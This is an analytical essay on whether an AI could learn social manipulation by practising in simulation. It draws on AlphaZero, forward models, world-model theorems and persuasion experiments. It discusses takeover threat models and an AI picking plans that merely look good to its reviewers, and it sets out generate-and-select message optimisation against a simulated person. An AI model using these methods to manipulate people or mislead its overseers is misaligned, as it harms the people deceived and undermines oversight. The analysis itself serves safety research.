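# Does a simulator good enough to teach social skill already require that skill?

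## What is the circularity objection?

The circularity objection holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can't learn social skill by practising in simulation. Computer programs became far better than any human at chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves. Some people expect future systems to pick up other abilities in much the same way, including how to persuade, bargain, deceive and get a decision through an organisation. According to the objection, this won't work for social skill because the system would need simulated people who react as real ones do, and nobody can build those without already having the understanding of people that the practice was meant to supply.

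Whether this objection is right matters a good deal. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. An AI that could learn this skill within weeks, out of sight in a data centre, would pose a different problem from one that needed years of dealing with real customers, voters and officials.

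### How AlphaZero learned

The model case of learning by simulation is AlphaZero, a program that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017. Earlier programs relied on human experience. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew on centuries of chess wisdom, and DeepMind's AlphaGo was trained on tens of thousands of human games before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts that DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from the rules of Go and random moves, and eventually won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero also started from scratch, outperformed AlphaGo Zero, and mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well.

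AlphaZero learned a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, in this case a move to each position on the board. It learned the policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) based on the outcome, and adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. AlphaZero's reward was very simple: plus one for a win, zero for a draw, and minus one for a loss.

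The program's opponent was a copy of itself, an arrangement called self-play. The two sides were therefore always evenly matched, and any trick one side discovered was immediately available to the other. "You can never rest, you must always improve," Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine. No program can record the right reply to every possible position, so AlphaZero kept its policy in a deep neural network, a large adjustable formula that can apply patterns from some positions to new ones. For each position, the network produced a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the final result. A search then followed the promising moves several turns ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusted the network so that its probabilities moved closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results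 of the games.

Both the games and the search needed a simulator, a program *f* that takes a situation *s* and an action *a* and produces the next situation, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*). Learning then means finding the policy that earns the highest average reward when *f* supplies the consequences. For chess, *f* is the rulebook. It is short, and a computer can run through it millions of times with very little computation. It also contains no errors. Simulated chess is the same game as real chess, so a policy that wins in simulation also wins in a real match.

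Developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in a similar way. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares the virtual environments developers build for this training to video games. The model takes actions, earns points for the outcomes, and can repeat the process potentially billions of times.

### When the rules are people's reactions

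Suppose now that the task is to get a purchasing manager to sign a contract. The situation *s* includes everything the two sides have said so far, along with what the manager wants, what she suspects and what her boss told her this morning. The action *a* is the next sentence said to her. The situation that follows, *s′*, depends on how she reacts, and no rulebook lists her reactions. At best, each has a probability, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which somebody has to estimate and may get wrong.

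Self-play doesn't get around this. In chess, it hardly matters whether the practice partner plays like a human, because one side's gain is the other's loss, and a policy that can hold its own against an excellent opponent will, with occasional exceptions, beat a mediocre one. In persuasion, the partner has to respond like a human. Two copies of a program can become very good at persuading each other without learning whether a given sentence calms a purchasing manager or insults her, because that depends on how purchasing managers react.

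Hidden information is a lesser obstacle, though people often name it as the difference between games and life. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus finished a 20-day competition $1.7 million ahead of four professional players. It couldn't see their cards, but it could practice real poker because the game's rules are as exact as those of chess. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all these successes had come in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, stressed the difference between "a true perfect model of the environment and a learned estimated one". Sutskever was more hopeful and thought self-play might help train dialogue systems.

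### The argument, step by step

Call the social ability to be learned the target skill, whether it is persuading one person or getting a decision through a ministry. Call a simulator faithful if its reactions match those of real people closely enough that what works in it works on them. The objection then runs as follows:

1. Practice in a simulator teaches the target skill only if the simulator is faithful.
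2. A faithful simulator must predict how people would react to the moves of which the skill consists: the flattery, the well-timed concession, the veiled threat.
3. Whoever can predict those reactions already has the skill.
4. So practice in a simulator cannot be where the skill comes from.

The argument also appears in looser forms in casual discussion. A reader of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, came close to the full circular argument in a passing comment on one of Lee's essays. The reader feared, adding a smiley, that the only way to get a good world simulator for training an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human abilities) was "to have another AGI in the first place", one that could gather the data and build the simulator.

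The first premise is the least controversial. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game of alliances and betrayals that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his turns against imagined opponents, and by about the fifth minute the real opponents have made the plan worthless. *The Eon of Simulation*, an essay on self-improving AI, makes the same point about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems. Getting better at a benchmark is real improvement, but only within the world the test simulates. How closely a simulation must match reality remains an open question.

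The second premise implies that a simulator could be right about nearly everything people do in conversation and still be useless for teaching social skill, if it is wrong about how they react to rare, skilful moves. Most talk isn't expert manipulation, so a simulator that copies ordinary talk well may have been trained on few examples of what the learner needs to practise.

The objection depends mostly on its third premise, which isn't obviously true. The equivalent premise about chess is clearly false, since a child can know exactly what every move does to the board and still play terribly. The premise looks more plausible for people, because knowing that flattery works on a particular manager seems to be most of what one needs to flatter her. But *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, an essay on whether language models could improve themselves at runaway speed, observes that a very large model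 might portray average humans better than any novelist or improvising actor could, while the humans it portrays remain average. Such a model would have, in some sense, a deep knowledge of people without any of its characters being a master manipulator as a result.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion concerns only the first time the skill appears. People who understood aircraft built flight simulators that now teach others to fly, and a socially skilled team could likewise build a simulator that taught its skill to a machine. So the objection applies to a system that is supposed to acquire the skill without anyone's help, or to end up with more of it than anyone has had before. The worry about AI takeover usually involves one of these two cases.

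### How strong is the "cannot"?

People mean different things by the circularity objection. In the logical version, a simulator can teach nothing new, because everything a learner might discover in it follows from how it works. Whoever has the simulator already has the lesson, however much computing they do. Lee took a position near this one when a reader asked him why language models couldn't write training material for one another. He replied in the comments at Understanding AI that in most domains such synthetic data can only summarise what is already in the training set, and that new knowledge comes from "only interactions with the external world". He granted, though, that today's models are bad at absorbing their training data and that synthetic data might help with this. A model that holds a skill in some unabsorbed form and can't yet use it lacks the skill for practical purposes, and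 practice might make it usable. AlphaZero poses an obvious difficulty for the logical version, since it learned to play chess well from rules that include no advice on how to do so, though whether it gained any information is a separate question.

If the logical version of the objection were true, it would be reassuring about AI risk. A system sealed off from people could not become better at manipulating them, however long it ran. An initial test of its social skill would therefore stay valid no matter how much computing power its owners added.

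The evidential version of the objection allows that practice in a simulator might teach a great deal, but holds that a faithful simulator needs facts about people that only outside trials supply. In an outside trial, the learner tries something on real people or institutions and sees the real result. This is Lee's main argument. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (November 2023), he argued that chess had misled people. Because its rules are simple and fully known, more computing power always makes a chess program stronger, whereas running an organisation or inventing a technology depends at least as much on knowledge. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament, and start-up founders learn whether anyone wants their product by trying to sell it. Lee's sequel, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*,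 applies the lesson to simulators. It argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data, and calls gathering data "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

None of this is strictly circular. Someone can record ten thousand negotiations without being good at negotiating, so Lee's claim does not affect the third premise. His claim does require that the data be missing, and his readers challenged him on that. When Lee argued that engineers can only find out whether a simulated rocket leaves out something important by launching a real one, a reader answered that they could also look at past data, and that nobody builds a skyscraper by putting up prototypes and watching them fall down. The same reader called the contrast between chess and life a category error, since the world also runs on rules, those of physics. Another replied that nobody knows the rules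 of real life in the sense that matters, and pointed to how few people had expected Russia to get bogged down in Ukraine. The second reader seems right about physics, because nobody can compute a manager's mood from her atoms. The first reader has the stronger argument about past data, because people have left an immense record of how they react to one another. The open question is whether that record covers the moves that a manipulator would want to learn.

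Reed gives the fullest recent case that simulation can't supply what training text lacks. For most tasks, he argues, the text developers use to train models contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task, as if DeepMind had trained AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess. Even predicting that text perfectly would not teach a model to do the task. In his view, simulation can't fill the gap, first because a system with no access to the real task can't tell whether it is getting better at the task or only at its own test. His title refers to this problem through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Second, he suspects that some of the data doesn't exist anywhere until real people make real choices, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have nothing to work from. He borrows this idea from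 the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in a 1945 essay, which Lee also relies on, that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people.

Reed labels the Hayekian point as speculative, and it does seem stronger for markets and elections than for a single conversation. People take compliments in fairly regular ways, even though nobody has recorded how this particular manager will take this particular one. Reed's contrast between describing a task and doing it is also less clear here. He makes an exception for coding, where the text is the task itself. Persuading somebody by email or in an online argument is also done in text, and the internet has many examples, often with the other person's reply directly underneath. The contrast is clearer for becoming president, which takes more than writing text.

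If the evidential version is right, social skill would grow slowly and, more importantly, visibly. A machine would learn to handle people only as fast as it met them, and whoever controlled its access to people and to records of their behaviour would control its progress. Reed concludes that policymakers may be misplacing their growing attention to what AI companies do internally. But real contact may not be scarce. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), expects superhuman manipulation to come from such contact. Copies of one model can pool what they learn, so a model talking with a million users at once would gather a million hours of experience, or 114 years, in an hour. He notes that con artists become good by practising on hundreds of victims, and that a widely used chatbot could practise on far more people. By contrast, he thinks a model could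 practise hacking on open-source code before it touched a target, but he describes no such rehearsal for manipulation. Someone who accepts the evidential version should therefore shift some of their concern from AI isolated in data centres to widely used products.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a different answer to the data argument. It accepts that AI systems will need real-world data for real-world jobs but disputes how much. If AI systems doing AI research find ways to learn from as few examples as a human needs, a thousand people per job could supply about 300 years of experience by recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months. Collecting data would then be a delay rather than a barrier. The calculation assumes that organisations agree to share what they know, which the essay treats as its larger uncertainty. Footage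 of a skilled manipulator at work is also presumably harder to get than footage of an accountant.

The practical version of the objection is the weaker claim that building a faithful simulator of people, even if possible, would take as much effort as learning from people directly, so there would be no gain. Much of the material for this argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. In both cases better technology produced better practice data, which produced better technology. AlphaZero repeated this cycle over a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because every round put real people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is tacit and unwritten, so a system may have to learn each organisation separately. They also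 argue that societies probably won't allow, and shouldn't allow, experiments on people to be scaled up rapidly for AI development.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend a "big world hypothesis", the view that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that every approximation of it needs constant updating. If they are right, a simulator of people would need continued work after it was built.

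However, Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on experimenting with people are also reasons to build simulators, because the slower, riskier and more heavily regulated outside trials are, the more a developer should be willing to pay to avoid them. The online discussion *I think I agree with this* presents two very different views of the expense. One is that building a training environment by hand for every human skill would be ruinously expensive and slow. The other is that the AI companies are huge and are assembling a pipeline that finds the valuable skills their models lack and builds environments for each in turn. If the practical version of the objection is right, machine manipulators would come later and cost more than the example of AlphaZero suggests, but this would be reassuring only while simulators remained expensive to build.

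### What the other side expects

Some scepticism about machine persuasion has nothing to do with simulators. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans are already close to the limit. They point out that people in some laboratory tests of persuasion give up nothing if they are persuaded, and that in others they give up little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. Someone who believes in such a limit can accept that simulated practice works well and still deny that the results will be alarming. The circularity objection is about how the skill is acquired, so evidence for or against a limit doesn't affect it.

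According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom, the usual target of these arguments, thinks that an AI with strong research skills might build its own social skills by whatever method works. Simulating people would be one candidate, but his case doesn't depend on it. When Lee objected in an interview about nanotechnology that trial and error would be needed, Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could search a huge space of designs and pick one that is robust to uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Applied to people, this would mean choosing manoeuvres that work on nearly everybody over those that depend on the fine detail of one person's psychology, which would lower the accuracy that the first premise requires. It is doubtful that people can be manipulated so easily. *Risks from AI persuasion* otherwise describes persuasion as a natural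 and "easy-to-train-for" use of AI, but it cites an evolutionary argument that there shouldn't be easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate a human.

The main reply to the objection is based on language models, which learn to predict how a text continues. Much of the text they learn from consists of people reacting to one another. The pseudonymous writer janus, whose essay "Simulators" *Links through which to Think about AI* retells, argued that such a model is a simulator that can imitate almost any character. The reader who feared that an AGI simulator would take another AGI suggested in the same comment at Understanding AI that one language model might act as the "game master" of a role-playing game in which another AI tries things out. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) proposes using language models to generate data that can stand in for the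 behaviour of human research subjects, and Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, develops them as substitutes for human users, including as conversation partners for training. If the simulated people are good enough, an AI system could try a thousand openings on an imagined purchasing manager and use only the best of them on the real one, without any outside trials. This reply is aimed at the third premise, that whoever can predict people's reactions already has the skill. A faithful simulator must still predict reactions, but here the predictions come from reading, and a model might have them without yet knowing how to use them, so practice could still help. The reply also weakens the evidential version, because human writing is real-world data that somebody has already collected. A defender of the objection can respond that a model which predicts people so well already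 has the skill, but that would mean the model learned to manipulate people just by reading, and the objection would no longer be reassuring.

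## Does being able to predict people already include knowing how to influence them?

The third premise of the circularity objection treats predicting how people will react and knowing how to get the reaction one wants as the same ability. Researchers who study bodily movement distinguish the two, calling them forward and inverse models. A forward model predicts the result of an action, such as where the hand will end up after a given command to the muscles. An inverse model finds the action that will produce a wanted result, such as the command that will move the hand to a given place.

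A simulator of people is a forward model, because it takes a remark and predicts the reaction. A persuader starts from a desired reaction, such as a signature on a contract, and has to find a remark that will produce it, which is what an inverse model does. *A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction* (Wolpert, Doya and Kawato, 2003) applies this distinction to social life, with speech and gestures in place of muscle commands and the other person's state of mind in place of the arm's position.

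They regard the forward model as easier to learn. After every action, the learner can compare the predicted result with the actual one, and the difference shows directly how to correct the prediction. The inverse model gets no such correction. A dart player can see that the dart landed too far to the left, but not how to change the muscle commands that threw it. Likewise, a seller whose offer makes the purchasing manager frown can tell that the sentence was wrong, but not what to say instead. Sometimes more than one sentence would have worked, which creates a further problem. If either a joke or a solemn appeal would have won the manager over, a learner that blends the two may produce something that fails.

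A forward model offers a way out. Wolpert and colleagues describe a method called distal supervised learning, which Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart published in 1992. It uses the forward model to turn an error in the result into a correction to the action. In a simple version, the learner first tries out many actions and trains a forward model *f̂* on what happens. It then leaves *f̂* alone and trains a policy. If the wanted result is *g* and the policy proposes the action *a*, the predicted miss is *g* − *f̂*(*a*). The slope of the forward model, ∂*f̂*/∂*a*, shows how a small change in the action would move the predicted result. The learner therefore shifts the action in proportion to

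(*g* − *f̂*(*a*)) × ∂*f̂*/∂*a*

and adjusts the policy so that it proposes something closer to the shifted action next time. If the dart is going to land too low and more force would raise it, the correction is more force. Sentences don't vary smoothly as force does, so a program learning to persuade would more likely try different sentences on the forward model and reinforce the ones with good predicted results. The principle is the same.

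*Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, an early paper on the method, adds that a learner can often learn the forward model separately, because the model depends only on the system being controlled. For people, this means a faithful simulator could exist before anyone had a policy for influencing the people in it.

Wolpert and colleagues think a forward model of a person is easier to learn than an inverse model, but still not easy. An arm responds within a fraction of a second, while a person may take days. Much of what determines the person's response can't be observed. A baby can try any command on its own arm, but nobody can try an arbitrary series of remarks on another person, who may break off contact after a bad one. The researchers suggest that people manage anyway because their brains are alike, so each person can use their own mind as a starting model of someone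 else's. A machine can't assume that people resemble it and would have to get its starting model from somewhere else, such as text.

### A simulator without a policy

A made-up example shows how far apart a simulator and a policy can be. Suppose that listeners come in two types, which look the same from outside, and that a persuader can either cite statistics or tell a personal story. The simulator contains the following chances that a listener will agree:

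| | Statistics | Personal story |
|---|---|---|
| Type A (60% of listeners) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Type B (40% of listeners) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Citing statistics to everyone succeeds with 34% of listeners (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1), while telling everyone the story succeeds with 30% (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6). Someone choosing between these two policies would pick statistics.

A third option is for the persuader to open with a question whose answer reveals the listener's type. The question annoys 5% of listeners, who walk away, but everyone who stays hears the message that suits them. This succeeds with 0.95 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 51.3% of listeners, about 1.5 times as many as statistics alone. Asking first would remain the best policy unless the question drove away more than about 37% of listeners.

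The simulator contains only reactions: how each type of listener responds to the statistics, how each responds to the story, and what happens after the question. It doesn't contain the advice to ask the question first. Someone could correctly predict every reaction, never work out which approach succeeds most often, and keep reciting statistics with a success rate of 34%. The question is also easy to overlook because it persuades nobody by itself. A persuader has to plan two steps ahead to see its value, and one who always chose the remark most likely to win immediate agreement would never ask it.

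A learner also wouldn't need to calculate which policy works better. It could try each one in a hundred simulated conversations and count the successes. That comparison would favor asking first over statistics more than 99 times in 100. Running it on real people would require two hundred of them. Choosing or learning actions by their predicted results, instead of by trying them on real people, is planning in imagination. In this example, it supplies a skill that the simulator alone did not.

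### Generating many messages and keeping the best

A defender of the third premise can answer that the calculation took only a minute. If turning predictions into a policy is that easy, anyone who has the predictions has the skill for practical purposes.

The answer becomes stronger with a better simulator. If the simulator is accurate for any message, its owner doesn't need to understand people or write well to persuade them. A program can generate messages more or less at random, run each through the simulator and keep the one with the best predicted reaction. If one message in a hundred would work very well, a batch of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only one in ten thousand would work, a batch of 30,000 gives the same chance and is still a small job for a computer. Selecting the best message takes a few lines of code, and all the knowledge of people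 is in the simulator. It therefore seems a quibble to say that the owner lacks the skill of persuasion because the program hasn't run yet.

This is a good argument, and for single messages it comes close to proving the third premise. A simulator that predicts the response to a fundraising letter or an advertisement predicts everything that matters about it. In longer dealings, the value of a remark depends on what comes afterwards, as with a move in chess, so picking the remark with the best immediate reaction isn't enough. A negotiation in which the seller speaks ten times, with a hundred possible remarks each time, allows 10²⁰ sequences of remarks, before counting the manager's possible replies. No program can try them all. It would need a selective search or a learned policy, as AlphaZero did, so practice would still add to what the simulator provides. It is uncertain how much of this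 planning persuasion needs, since good persuaders may not plan around other people's beliefs at all.

Being "accurate for any message" is also a demanding requirement. Generating thousands of unusual messages tests the simulator where it has the least evidence, and the message with the highest score may have it only because the simulator made an error.

If the defender is right, though, and a faithful simulator is as good as the skill, then anything that produces the simulator also produces the skill, whether or not anybody wanted a persuader. This applies beyond language models that learn about people by reading. A company might build simulated customers to test its help desk, or a social scientist might build simulated voters to try out survey questions. To get the skill along with the simulator, they would need only to compare predictions with records of what people did, and nobody on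 the team would have to be good at persuasion.

Someone who has a faithful simulator isn't far from having the skill, whether or not the third premise holds. If the premise is false, they can learn the skill by practicing in the simulator, and if it is nearly true, having the simulator already gives them the skill. The dispute therefore depends less on this premise than on whether anyone can get a faithful simulator without having the skill first.

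### Is modelling people close to manipulating them?

AI safety researchers have had a related debate about whether to let powerful systems model people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urge caution in *Thoughts on Human Models*, writing that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They mean that a small change to a system with accurate models of people, perhaps just a programming mistake, could turn it into one that uses those models against people. A good psychological model would help such a system predict which mistakes its overseers might make and which loopholes they might miss.

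*Thoughts on Human Models* gives an example in which people are misled without any mistake or intention to deceive. An AI system designs a city's public transport, and human reviewers look over the plans. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about the reviewers, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. If it also has a model of what they approve of, it may find a plan that looks good but isn't, because such plans may be easier to find than good ones. The system is again generating options and selecting among them, this time for approval.

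One objection to this claim is that many accurate models of people are harmless. A police department could train a simple statistical model on its records to predict which crimes will be solved, and nobody would expect a small change to make that model capable of planning the perfect crime.

The objection is right about the police model, but for a reason that doesn't extend to simulators. The police model takes facts about a crime and returns a number, so a user can't enter a remark and see the predicted reaction. A forward model allows this, and its predictions must also be right when the user chooses the remark freely. A model can predict people well without meeting that second requirement. Suppose hospital records show that patients who received three reminder letters miss more appointments than patients who received none. A model trained on the records can predict correctly that someone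 who received three letters will probably miss the next appointment. But it would be wrong to infer that letters keep patients away, because the hospital writes to people who have already missed appointments. Someone who used the model to manipulate patients would therefore get bad advice.

Closeness can also mean that two things are hard to tell apart. Garrabrant has since emphasized this sense. An overseer who inspects a system's inner workings might be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but has much less hope of telling whether it is thinking about how to help people or how to manipulate them. For example, two programs could use the same simulator to select from the same pool of generated messages. One might pick the message that a patient is most likely to understand, and the other the message most likely to make her comply. The programs could differ only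 in the single line that defines the score.

The shared simulator could also help the person receiving a message, since an assistant that can predict that the message will mislead her could warn her. The attacker still has one advantage, because the assistant sees only the message the attacker chose and none of the ones it rejected. The chosen message may look like an ordinary argument that happens to be convincing.

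Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that modelling people is close to manipulating them, and nothing above shows that the two are the same. Their claim is weaker than the third premise, but it is enough to support their advice to put more work into useful AI systems that don't model people at all. They note that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models are of the second kind.

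### What general competence implies

The third premise is that prediction implies skill, but the best mathematical results on the subject show that skill implies prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate world model. A world model is a simulator that an AI system has learned, whether as a separate part or implicitly in its weights. In their setting, it consists of estimates of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability of each possible next situation *s′* given the current situation *s* and the agent's action *a*.

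Two numbers describe how competent the agent is. The first is the maximum depth *n* of the goals it can handle, where depth is the number of sub-goals it must reach in order. Getting a meeting, then an introduction to the manager's boss, then a signature would be a goal of depth three. A goal can also let the agent succeed by either of two routes. The second number is the failure rate δ, which limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one. For every goal up to depth *n*, an agent with δ = 0.2 is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. It may still fail often, because some goals are hard for any agent.

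Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues states that for *n* greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If a reaction occurs half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent always matches the best possible success rate on goals of depth up to 101, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.071. For an agent with half the best possible success rate, the bound rises only to 0.1. The bound is less helpful for rare reactions. At P = 0.01, the bound for the first agent is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so a very competent agent may still not know how one person in a hundred would react.

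The proof uses only the agent's choices, without looking inside it, to estimate how likely an action is to produce a given result in a given situation. An example is the chance that a random listener agrees after hearing the statistics. The agent is given a goal that requires it to try the statistics a hundred times and can be met in two ways. Either at most *r* of the tries succeed or more than *r* do, and the agent must commit to one alternative with its first move. A competent agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is very low and "at most *r*" when *r* is very high, so raising *r* one step at a time reveals where it switches. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, so if it switches at 34, the probability is about 0.34. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the failure rate appears in the bound.

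Richens and colleagues also tried this method on agents in a small random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

Their Theorem 2 shows the opposite for agents that pursue only immediate results. Nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's policy, however well it performs. In the example with two types of listener, a persuader with a single remark to make should cite statistics if they succeed 34% of the time and the story 30%, and should do the same if the figures are 90% and 10%. The persuader can therefore choose perfectly while knowing only which remark is more likely to succeed.

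The good regulator theorem of 1970 is usually cited for the claim that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it proves much less. A rule that takes the same action in every situation can qualify as a model under the theorem, even though it predicts nothing.

### Hidden minds and narrow skills

Theorem 1 assumes an environment much simpler than human interaction. The number of situations is finite, the probabilities never change, the agent sees everything that matters, and it can always get back from any situation to any other. The last assumption lets the agent repeat an action a hundred times under the same conditions. An agent dealing with people can't see what they are thinking, and it can't repeat an action under the same conditions. Hearing a pitch once changes the manager who hears it, and in Wolpert and colleagues' account, a person who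 breaks off contact after a bad remark may never come back.

Two papers from 2026 relax some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their situation. It requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between two opposite bets always gets at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for agents that don't act at random if they are competent at much simpler goals, each offering only two alternatives.

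In his result for hidden situations, the goals refer to the true situation, even where the agent can't see it. An agent may therefore reach a goal without noticing, which he himself points out is odd. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the theorem fails, and a perfect agent may know nothing of what lies behind its observations. In social terms, "she trusts me" is a goal about the hidden situation, while "she signs" is about something the agent can observe. The theorem gives no reason to think that an agent trained only to get signatures must have learned anything about trust.

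Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers bets on what an agent will observe after a given series of actions, and requires only that the agent do well on average. One of his results concerns memory. Suppose an agent has just questioned a listener and must bet on whether the personal story will persuade them. The right bet is yes for type B, which wins 60% of the time, and no for type A, which wins 90%. An agent that has forgotten the listener's answer must bet the same way on both types. Its best choice is always to bet no, which wins only 40% of the time with type B, a third less often than the right bet. If the two types are equally common, the average shortfall is a sixth. Nayebi's theorem gives exactly this as the minimum for an agent without that memory, so an agent that does better must be keeping track of which type it is talking to.

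He stresses that what an agent must know depends on its tasks. A theorem of this kind cannot show that an agent draws a distinction that none of its tasks depend on. Perfect performance on simple yes-or-no bets proves only that the agent can tell which outcome is more likely. Recovering the probabilities takes bets at many different odds. A program that sells one product over the telephone from a short list of openings might therefore do very well and contain almost nothing that could be called a simulator of people.

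These results don't change the case for the third premise. They show that broad competence requires a world model, but it doesn't follow that having a world model makes an agent competent. Richens and colleagues observe that someone with an accurate model can use it to find good policies for any well-defined goal without further contact with the environment, which is a more general form of the argument from generating and selecting. But they note that an agent may learn a good model and still perform badly because it plans badly. The reciter of statistics, with its 34% success rate, is an example.

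A system that must handle all sorts of people, over long periods and for all sorts of ends, needs something like a faithful simulator. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If nobody can learn that model in advance, the agent will have to learn it while acting, and no faster than the world responds. This favours the evidential version of the objection, according to which a simulator needs facts that only real people can supply. But the objection doesn't apply to a narrow skill. A program could become very good at a single confidence trick by imitation, or by trial and error on real victims, without a simulator and so without circularity.

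The theorems are also about what a finished agent contains, not the order in which it acquired each part. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent develops a model during training because it can't do well on many tasks without one, and that the model then helps with tasks the agent never trained on. If so, neither the simulator nor the skill has to come first. A learner could start with a rough simulator and a clumsy policy and improve both together, as long as something outside the simulator corrects its mistakes.

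## Do prediction and persuasion come apart in experiments?

If predicting people and influencing them were a single ability, a system that was good at one would be good at the other. Psychologists study this kind of prediction as theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In their classic test, a girl named Sally puts a marble in a basket and doesn't see somebody move it to a box. Children who expect Sally to look in the basket understand that she can believe something false. Language models now pass many written tests of this kind, so researchers have started asking whether the models use such understanding and whether they need it to persuade people.

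### Inferring a belief without using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and, once told she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 95.6% of the time about what people knew, 49.5% about what they would do, and 15.3% about whether they had acted reasonably. It usually blamed people like Mary for ignoring a problem, even though it had answered that they didn't know about it. GPT-5, from 2025, scored higher on all three questions (98.5%, 64.4% and 40.0%) but was still much worse on the second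 and third than on the first.

Repeating a model's own first answer in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9% and its score on reasonableness from 24.9% to 84.1%. The two other models tested this way gained about as much on behaviour but far less on reasonableness. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in small open models. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 99.4% of the mental states but predicted only 28.9% of the behaviour, which rose to 63.2% with a reminder. They caution that such gains don't prove the model had all the necessary knowledge from the start. Still, these models seem to have a good deal of knowledge about people that they don't use unless reminded.

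SimpleToM shows a gap between identifying what people believe and predicting what they do. It doesn't test persuasion, because nobody in it tries to influence Mary. The gap still matters here because a simulator has to predict what people do, and it can fail at that even when it identifies their beliefs correctly.

Stronger models have become much better at acting on what someone else knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tested pairs of language-model players, each with a profession, who tried to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. A baker and a chemist might see "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "mixture" is the sensible choice. If only the baker knows, the baker should pick "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think of baking. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the sensible choice nearly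 every time in both situations. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of the other 13 models did so in only 20–30% of games. Even Gemini struggled when neither player knew anything about the other and the neutral "house" was best, unless the prompt told it to think about its partner's knowledge.

### Persuading by telling only part of the truth

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested influence directly. In their game, MindGames, a persuader and a listener discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and the public's trust in them, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener knows only five, has their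 own likes and dislikes, and initially prefers C. Learning two of the missing facts would move the listener to A, but learning all four would lead them to choose B, so the persuader has to share some facts and withhold others.

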